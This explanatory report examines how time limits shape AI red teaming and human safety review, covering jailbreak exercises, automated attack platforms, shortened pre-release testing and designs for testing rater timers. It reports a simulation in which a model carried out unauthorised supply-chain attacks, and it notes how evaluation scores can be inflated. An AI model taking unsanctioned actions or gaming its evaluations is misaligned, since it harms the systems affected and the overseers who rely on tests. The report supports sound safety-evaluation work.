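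Testers find the easy flaws first, so discovery curves for a whole set of flaws flatten sooner than the formula for a single flaw would suggest. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for automated attackers, with the budget counted in attack strategies instead of hours. Against one open-weight model, the attackers scored 68 out of 100 for harmful tasks completed when they could try five strategies per task, and 73 when they could try ten. If every task had been equally hard, the score with ten strategies should have been about 90, though this comparison is rough because the score also gives credit for partly completed tasks. The paper summarises each curve by the area under it, which separates a model that fails at the first strategy from one that fails only at the tenth.

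### From half an hour to thousands of hours

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises with human red teamers and 190 automated methods. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. They classified only nine of the 38 human exercises by duration, with two under an hour, four lasting hours or days and three lasting weeks. Many published reports probably omit the duration, although a count of flaws means little without it.

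The researchers then ran an experiment, but they used AI agents as attackers and varied the wording of the instructions while keeping time and other resources fixed. No published study seems to have randomly assigned human red teamers to shorter and longer time budgets.

In OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 red teamers attacked a model at five levels of computing effort, in random order and without knowing which level they faced. The model was clearly easiest to break at the lowest level. Nearly the same design could measure how time pressure affects red teaming, by varying the testers' time instead of the model's computing effort.

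Comparing existing exercises can't replace such an experiment. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams worked under time limits, while expert teams had more open-ended access. If the experts found more problems, the reason could be their expertise or their extra time.

Four exercises illustrate how much time budgets differ. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced red teamers to elicit 240 prohibited behaviours from defended models and, separately, to recover biosecurity knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic invited outsiders to defeat its filters. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and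 Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans to draw out stereotypes about graduates of regional universities, a prejudice all of them had experienced.

| Exercise | Time budget | Pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 30 minutes | Money | A dataset of about 38,000 entries |
| Li and colleagues | At most 30 minutes per person for each behaviour; 240 hours in total for biosecurity | – | 537 successful conversations |
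| *Constitutional Classifiers* | An estimated 3,241 to 7,417 hours in total | Bounties | 113 reports, of which 17 did not apply |
| Kim and colleagues | 45 minutes | A fixed $38 for the whole visit | 52 successes in 82 attempts |

Participants in the Korean study averaged one success per 17 minutes of work, whereas Anthropic's programme received one applicable report per 34 to 77 hours. Anthropic's testers faced filters built to stop them and reported only results they thought worth submitting, so the gap doesn't mean they were slow. The hours are also uncertain by a factor of two, because Anthropic estimated them from the timing of queries and from a survey in which testers may have overstated their effort.

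### How long people take to get started

The times that Li and colleagues recorded suggest that their red teamers needed a while to become effective. In 30-minute sessions, successful attacks against four different defences took an average of 12.6, 13.9, 16.5 and 17.3 minutes. If the chance of finding a successful attack on each behaviour had stayed constant throughout the session, more successes would have come in the first 15 minutes than in the last 15, and no average could have exceeded 15 minutes, whatever the mixture of easy and hard behaviours. Two averages did, so success must have become more likely as those attempts went on, perhaps because more than 90% of successes took several messages. If there was a start-up period followed by a constant success rate, that period would have to last at least four or five minutes, about a sixth of the session, to produce the highest average,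 even though most of the red teamers had tested several leading models before.

Beginners probably need longer. Most participants in the study by Kim and colleagues had stalled conversations and failed prompts at first, even after a 20-minute introduction, but improved markedly after their first success. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and four found it adequate. On scales from 1 to 10, they rated their effort at 8.4 and the time pressure at 5.5, so people can run out of time without feeling especially rushed.

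Longer sessions can also distress participants. They reported much more distress after the 45-minute session than before it, five had reactions that worried the researchers, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. They were provoking insults against a group they belonged to, which is presumably harder to bear than getting a model to explain how to pick a lock. For such material, several short sessions with the same people might be better than one long one, since they would only have to learn the task once.

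Average times to success can badly understate how long a flaw takes to find. In the biosecurity task, successful attempts took Li and colleagues' red teamers 20.5 minutes on average, but the team spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Even if it had succeeded on every question, the successful attempts would account for only about 15 of those hours. Most of the rest presumably went into failed attempts, and an organiser who budgeted 20 minutes per question would allow far too little time.

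### Which flaws a short session misses

Li and colleagues had planned 30-minute attempts for biosecurity too, but their red teamers had no technical training in the subject and struggled to succeed in that time. Removing the limit helped, but the success rate stayed below the rates for the 240 other behaviours. The researchers suspect that attackers need expertise in the field.

The flaws that remain in the strongest recent models seem to take persistence to find. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used software to pursue 7,826 harmful aims. Attacks that stayed the same whatever the model replied almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. A red teamer with half an hour who starts with well-known attacks may spend most of it on flaws the developer has already fixed.

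Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teams currently favour risks that are easily measured, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. Testers with little time have even more reason to begin with these, since they already know what a success would look like. To show that a model subtly favours applicants from one university over another, they might have to compare dozens of answers, none of which looks harmful on its own.

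Participants in the Korean study, however, did find subtle harm in short sessions. They knew the stereotype from job interviews and family meals, so they could choose which situations to try and recognise a slight that an outsider might have read as neutral. How often testers find a flaw depends as much on who they are as on the flaw itself. Choosing 20 people who know the harm firsthand may therefore uncover more subtle harm than doubling the time given to 20 who don't. No one has tested whether the same people find a smaller share of subtle flaws when they have less time.

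Some exercises also give testers a second task in the same time. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an event at an American cybersecurity conference in October 2024, where two teams attacked office software from four developers. The teams also had to assess how useful a government list of AI risks was as a guide to red teaming. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier exercise, which should have reduced the time spent learning the basics. But it may also have favoured people who were good at scoring points in that exercise over those who would have noticed something new.

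### Paying for each success

Suppose a tester earns $20 for every successful attack. The tester can produce a variation on a known attack every ten minutes, but needs two hours on average to find a new kind. The tester would then earn $120 an hour from variations but only $10 an hour from new kinds. An organiser would have to pay 12 times as much for a new kind of attack to make the hourly earnings equal.

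Short sessions encourage repetition even without such pay. With 20 minutes left, the same tester can expect to finish two more variations but has only a 15% chance of finding a new kind of flaw. Anyone who wants to end the session with results to report will choose the variations.

Kim and colleagues paid all participants the same amount regardless of success, and participants still reused what had worked. One participant made eight attacks, five of which used the same basic approach with different details. The most popular approach appeared in 37 attempts. The researchers had given participants a few starting approaches, which may have narrowed the variety further. The study can't show whether paying per success would have increased the repetition.

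Variations have some value because they show a developer how far a flaw extends and give anyone checking a repair more than one example to test. But an organiser who reports each success as a separate flaw can overstate the number of flaws, since fifty successes may come from only three.

OpenAI's experiment with 40 red teamers avoided part of this problem. Testers had to produce 20 successful prompts at each level of computing effort, spread evenly, and reviewers checked that the successes were varied and severe. The main result was the average number of attempts per success, which doesn't reward anyone for repeating an easy attack. But this design doesn't fix the testing time in advance, so a robust model takes longer to test, which a developer with a launch date may not accept.

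### The same budget finds less in a safer model

As safeguards improve, red teamers find flaws more slowly, and a time budget that was once generous becomes too short. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as the other's. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

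If the weaker model took ten minutes to break on average, a fortyfold difference would mean nearly seven hours for the stronger one. A tester with 30 minutes would then have a 95% chance of breaking the weaker model and a 7% chance of breaking the stronger. Some of that difference is real protection, since many attackers give up after half an hour. But someone who spent eight hours would still have a 70% chance of breaking the stronger model. A developer who kept using 30-minute sessions would find almost no flaws and might conclude that there were almost none left.

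Testers' access also affects how much they find in a given time. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in its July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for many different requests. AISI developed some of these jailbreaks within hours, but it had extensive access that ordinary users lack.

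In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured the budget in money, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The costs varied more than a hundredfold, which puts the weakest model below about $140. At $100 an hour, $14,000 would buy 140 hours of a specialist's time.

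The two results for GPT-5.6 may both be right, even though they appear to conflict. AISI's extra access could have let it find in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks, and the two organisations may have tested different versions or set different standards for success. A claim that a model "withstood red teaming" is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the hours or money spent, the testers' expertise and the access they had.

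### Shorter testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 model had only days. People involved said that tests were less thorough and resources were insufficient. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester as saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", and adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

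OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The testers and the company could both be right, because automated tests may cover the known risks in days while the people searching for unknown ones run out of time. The reports don't settle the matter, because they give the length of the testing period but not the hours people worked or the flaws they missed.

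Calendar time matters less if a company can add testers. Ten people working full time put in about 10,400 hours in six months, but only 400 in a week. For a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find on average, that cuts the chance of finding it from almost 100% to 33%. Matching the six-month total in one week would take 260 testers, who would all have to learn the system at the same time, and few companies could find that many people with the right expertise at short notice.

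Extra testers can't help with problems that take a long time to appear. annawang's proposal for a legal minimum testing period lists swarms of AI agents, long tasks and memory as areas where short tests are likely to miss problems. If an agent starts to misbehave only after running for five days, a company that tests for three days will not see it, however many people it hires. This is the best argument for setting a minimum number of days rather than hours worked.

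Any such minimum needs a rule for when the testing period begins. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and testers may spend months on early versions but only days on the released one. "Six months" and "a few days" could then both accurately describe the same programme. Annawang suggests counting from the day the developer files a digital fingerprint of a version with an auditor, with an exception for emergencies. Testing early versions is still useful because many flaws persist through training, but it can't reveal flaws introduced in the last stage.

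In August 2026 OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which presents stronger monitoring, alignment research and security as guides to how fast the company develops models. The company cited a recent security incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach OpenAI's highest danger level for cyberattacks. Slower development would give red teamers more time only if the company gave them some of the added weeks. A developer could wait months for better monitoring and still leave testers only a week with the final version.

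### What automation leaves to people

Automation lets red teams make many more attempts in a limited time. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a test on the security company Dreadnode's platform in which an AI agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours. The human operator only described the aims and reviewed the results. The paper concludes that such tools reduce red teaming from weeks to hours. That may be true for flaws that the software can reach, but a faster test doesn't show what an expert would have found in several weeks.

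Software that makes 100 times as many attempts per hour may raise the discovery rate of some flaws a hundredfold, but the rate stays at zero for flaws that its methods can't find. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which tested three defences, the share of behaviours on which human red teamers succeeded was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than for six automated methods combined. The human red teamers also had more success against one defence than against another that had looked weaker in automated tests. Automated attacks have improved greatly since 2024, so these figures are out of date, but developers still can't assume that a model which resists software will resist people.

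People still decide what the software looks for. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of a successful attack almost as much as changing the model under attack. A team that has to write its instructions in an afternoon could therefore leave out a whole category of harm, and more computing time would not correct the omission.

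Software can now also create the test scenarios. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used language models to simulate entire cybersecurity exercises (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in these simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Simulation means testers don't have to build a realistic network for every scenario or risk harming real ones. Someone still has to judge whether a model's behaviour in a simulation predicts what it would do outside one.

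As software takes over more of the search, more of the human work is reading what it finds. Someone reviewing all 674 attacks from the Dreadnode test in an eight-hour day would have about 43 seconds for each, roughly the pace of a busy content moderator. Automated judges can sort the results first, but they may discard the subtle cases that a person should see. A red team can then run as many attacks as it wants and still miss a flaw that the software triggered, because nobody had time to recognise it.

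## Measures against hurried judgement, and how to test a time limit

Giving evaluators more time is the obvious remedy for hurried judgement, but doubling the time for every item doubles the labour cost. Cheaper measures either make the work quicker or shift time to the items that need it. Few studies of these measures put participants under time pressure, so most show only how a measure works at an ordinary pace.

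### Explanations that save time

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came without help, and a third with a general description of the rule the post seemed to break. In the rest, tags marked the words that named a target and the words that attacked it.

The tags cut the average decision time of about 18.1 seconds by 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%. The general descriptions saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at them only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on hateful posts with wrong explanations. However, nine in ten posts broke the rules, so a moderator who flagged everything would have scored 90%. The result is therefore weak evidence about queues in which harm is rare and people tend to miss more of it.

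The explanations were also better than software could then produce. The researchers took them from a human-annotated dataset and deliberately spoiled some, so that 80% were correct. The best published model at the time scored 53 out of 100 on the same task.

Whether the tags reduce haste depends on what the employer does with the saved time. Over 100 posts, the tags save 134 seconds, enough to give five difficult posts an extra 27 seconds each. But if the employer raises the quota by about 125 posts per eight-hour day, the moderators are as hurried as before.

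### AI advice under time pressure

An AI system can also suggest the answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested whether people should see the suggestion before or after making their own judgement. In the second of two experiments, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and the researchers measured overreliance as the share of its other recommendations that people accepted.

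| Clock | AI advice | Time per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 86 s | 66% | – |
| No | Before own judgement | 76 s | 77% | 41% |
| No | After own judgement | 79 s | 79% | 36% |
| Yes | None | 44 s | 51% | – |
| Yes | Before own judgement | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Yes | After own judgement | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw advice before making a judgement were faster and more prone to copy its mistakes than people who judged first, while the small difference in accuracy could be chance. An employer who counted correct answers per hour would prefer showing the advice first, which yields about 65, compared with 50 for judging first (counting a second-best medicine as half right). But if an AI screener wrongly passed 100 subtly harmful answers and raters copied it at the same rates, those who saw its verdict first would let 59 through,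 compared with 44 for those who judged first.

An employer could reserve the slower arrangement for hard items and for people who tend to copy advice. On hard puzzles, such people were right 70% of the time when they judged first and 55% when they saw the advice first, although this comes from an exploratory analysis.

For severity ratings, the size of an error matters as well as its frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. About 7% of the time, wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct first estimate. A time limit did not make this happen more often, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and the resulting errors were larger. If an AI suggests a severity of 2 for an answer that deserves a 5, hurried raters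 might similarly end up further from the right score than unhurried ones.

Suggestions don't always save time, either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, a subjective task with no official answers. On the main dataset, those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per annotation, and those who saw none took 54. Part of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

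GPT-4's suggestions strongly influenced the labels. Majority votes by people working alone matched 40% of GPT-4's labels, while votes by people who saw its suggestions matched 81% to 87%. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4, its F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although the model had not changed. A developer could inflate a model's score in the same way by letting it suggest the safety labels it is later tested against.

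Each annotator also got two check questions with nearly unanimous answers. Annotators failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. A manager who relied on such checks would have missed the shift in the labels.

### Prompts and softer wording

Other measures add a step to the work. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, studied whether moderators come to believe false claims they see repeatedly. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 Covid-19 headlines were. They later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They called 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

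In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some judged the headlines' accuracy when they first saw them, while others judged how interesting they were. In the group that judged interest, repetition raised belief in false headlines by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. Judging accuracy first reduced this effect by 0.15 points, enough to eliminate it, although the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.28 points.

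This could help a moderator who sees the same false cure many times a week. But Lin and colleagues measured belief within a single session, without a time limit, and did not test decisions to remove posts. The question would also take up a sixth of the moderator's time if it took five seconds and the limit were 30 seconds per post.

*HateBuffer* is a tool meant to protect moderators from distress. It hides the target of a hateful comment and replaces offensive words with milder ones, but the moderator can click to see the original. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on 80 people, only 11 of whom had worked as moderators. Each person judged 100 comments, half of them hateful. In the table, recall is the hit rate.

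| Version | Accuracy | Recall | Time for 100 comments | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 79% | 62% | 18.1 min | 3.94 |
| Hidden targets | 75% | 54% | 18.1 min | 3.56 |
| Milder wording | 80% | 67% | 26.1 min | 3.66 |
| Both, with originals on request | 79% | 71% | 25.2 min | 3.58 |

None of the differences in accuracy or recall was significant. Only 20 people used each version, so the full tool could plausibly have raised recall by as much as 26 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 8. It did not reduce fatigue or negative emotion, although many participants said in interviews that it had helped them.

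Reviewing comments with the full tool took 39% longer than reviewing the originals, so a firm that adopted it without lowering its quotas would add to the pressure on its moderators. The firm would also need to collect severity ratings separately, on the original wording, because all three altered versions made people rate hateful comments as less severe.

### Sending doubtful items to slower review

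A firm can save time on easy items and spend it on doubtful ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where people and an AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

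People then had to judge only about a seventh of the sentences. In the same working hours, they could spend nearly seven times as long on each one, but the study did not test the effect of extra time.

Showing raters the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Showing its verdict and confidence made raters rely too much on the AI. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful.

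The weakness of this approach is that nobody rechecks confident mistakes. Going by the percentages, the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them with high confidence. A dangerous answer that looks reassuring is likely to be among the confident mistakes. A firm would therefore still need to send a random sample of confident passes to slow review.

Raters can also mark items they are unsure about for slower review, provided that marked items count towards their quota and marking them doesn't reduce their pay. In the accumulation model, a rater who spends one unit of time on each subtle item misses 31% of subtle harm. Spending three more units on the least certain third lowers this to 22%, but a rater who spends two units on every item takes about the same total time and misses 24%. Slower review of uncertain items helps much more when the queue has plenty of easy items, because those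 need no second look.

### Arbitration and assigned risk areas

Disagreement between raters is another sign of doubt. STAR, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, used it to decide which conversations needed a third opinion (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). Two annotators rated whether a chatbot had broken a rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", and gave their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a third rating.

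Arbitration takes a third rater's time only on disputed items, and the written reasons make it harder to settle a dispute by guessing. But, like majority voting, it can't help when both annotators take the same shortcut. STAR's threshold also left out some real disputes. One annotator could answer "probably not" and the other "probably" without triggering arbitration, although they disagreed about whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

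STAR also gave red teamers specific assignments, which could include a rule to break, a type of use and a demographic group to target. This should help most when time is short, because a tester who needs results can't switch to a familiar attack in another area. Weidinger and colleagues compared the resulting conversations with those from two exercises that were more open-ended. The STAR conversations mostly covered the assigned subjects and appeared no more tightly clustered than the others, which had drifted towards themes such as malicious use and personal data.

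The comparison shows that assignments can steer testers, but not whether assignments help them find more flaws per hour. Each extra instruction gives testers more to keep in mind and leaves them less freedom to pursue anything unexpected they notice. An organiser could assign most of the session and leave the rest open.

Annotators from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other annotators. There were no agreed correct answers, so the targeted group could have been better at recognising subtle insults or could have had a lower threshold for calling something a violation.

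### Known harms and pay for care

Seeding a queue with items known to be harmful measures how often raters miss harm and keeps harm from becoming so rare that they stop expecting it. If 1,000 items include ten harmful ones, adding 90 known harmful items raises the harmful share from 1% to about 9%. It also adds 9% to the workload and exposes raters to ten times as much harmful material, which is a serious drawback if the material is graphic. The seeded items have to include subtle harm and change often, or raters will learn to recognize them.

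*How Humans Help LLMs* examines showing raters some items twice to see whether they repeat their answers, a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose a rater repeats 95% of their answers when careful and half when choosing at random. If they are careful on 80% of items and choose at random on the rest, they would repeat 86% overall. The check catches random clicking, but it would miss a hurried rater who passes every item that contains no alarming word, because that rater would give the same answer both times.

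Expert audits can catch such shortcuts, but they need large samples. According to the same paper, on three of four datasets of human preferences, an expert would have to recheck 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell reliably who was working carefully. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that could be half the week's work. Many of the choices were so close that careful people would disagree about them, so an audit of clear safety violations should need fewer items.

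The paper also compares ways of turning such scores into pay. In its model, pay that rises steadily with the average score approaches the ideal result faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold. Quadrupling the number of checked items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to about half with the bonus.

Bonuses for catching rare seeded harms can have to be large to make careful checking worth a rater's time. Suppose a rater on piece rates earns $15 an hour, proper checking takes three extra minutes per answer, and one answer in 50 contains a subtle seeded harm. The extra time costs the rater 75 cents per answer. If it raises the chance of catching a seeded harm from 69% to 84%, it raises the chance of earning a bonus on any given answer by only 0.3 percentage points, so the bonus would have to be $250 to cover the lost earnings. Paying for the three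 minutes directly would cost 75 cents per answer. STAR paid its participants for time spent, which removes the financial penalty for care, though an employer still needs some check that people use the time well.

### How to test a time limit

An organisation can measure the effect of its own timer by randomly assigning raters to different limits, with one group having no limit and each rater keeping the same condition throughout. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and people who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it was removed. A firm that tested both conditions on the same raters could therefore underestimate the harm. All groups should earn the same hourly pay, since piece rates would hurry even the raters without a timer.

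Specialists working without time pressure then prepare the seeded items. They might grade a harm as blatant if it is visible at a glance, intermediate if it takes careful reading, and subtle if the rater has to look something up. Harms in all three grades should be about equally severe, so that severity doesn't distort the comparison. Each harmful item also needs a harmless twin, such as the same medical answer with the correct dose, to measure false alarms, and no rater should see both.

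The table shows invented results. The severity column averages the scores of all harmful items, counting those that raters passed as 1.

| Harm | Limit | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | None | 98% | 2% | 4.11 | 0.00 | 4.4 |
| Blatant | 3 minutes | 96% | 3% | 3.63 | 0.07 | 4.4 |
| Intermediate | None | 93% | 7% | 2.95 | 0.00 | 4.3 |
| Intermediate | 3 minutes | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 | 4.0 |
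| Subtle | None | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 | 3.9 |
| Subtle | 3 minutes | 69% | 16% | 1.49 | 0.25 | 3.4 |

In this example, the timer makes raters less sensitive to subtle harm and raises their criterion for flagging, so telling them to flag more readily would recover only some of the misses. Flagged items have an average severity score of 4.5 in every row, so the whole drop in mean severity comes from items that raters passed. If that average had also changed, the firm would need to compare scores item by item.

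The firm should count items that time out separately, and also calculate the results with those items treated as its software would treat them, for example as passes. If a rater catches every item of a grade, d′ becomes infinite. The usual correction is to add half an item to each of the four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes.

The number of seeded judgements needed in each group is roughly

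n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates without and with the timer. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise in subtle misses from 16% to 31%, each group needs about 120 judgements of subtle harm. A rise in blatant misses from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140. To show that the timer adds more misses of subtle harm than of blatant harm, a firm would need about 190 judgements of each grade in each group.

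These figures assume independent judgements, but a rater who misses one subtle harm is more likely to miss another. If each rater judges m subtle seeds and results from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten seeds per rater and a correlation of 0.1, 120 judgements become about 230, or 23 raters per group. With 30 seeds per rater, each group would still need about 16 raters, so recruiting more people usually helps more than giving each person more seeds. The seeds should also vary between raters, or the result may depend on a few unusual items.

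Keeping harmful items realistically rare makes the test long. Ten harmful seeds at each of the three grades make 30 per rater, and for these to be 5% of the queue, the rater has to judge 600 items. At five minutes each, that takes 50 hours. The firm can run the test during ordinary work, so most of those hours produce labels it needs anyway, but it should recheck a sample of the items that hurried raters passed.

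Finding no significant difference in a small test doesn't show that a timer is safe. A test with 50 judgements per group would probably miss even the rise from 16% to 31% in the miss rate for subtle harm. If the true miss rate is 16% in both groups, the firm would need about 660 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points at a one-sided 5% level. A manager who wants to shorten the timer should have to meet that standard.
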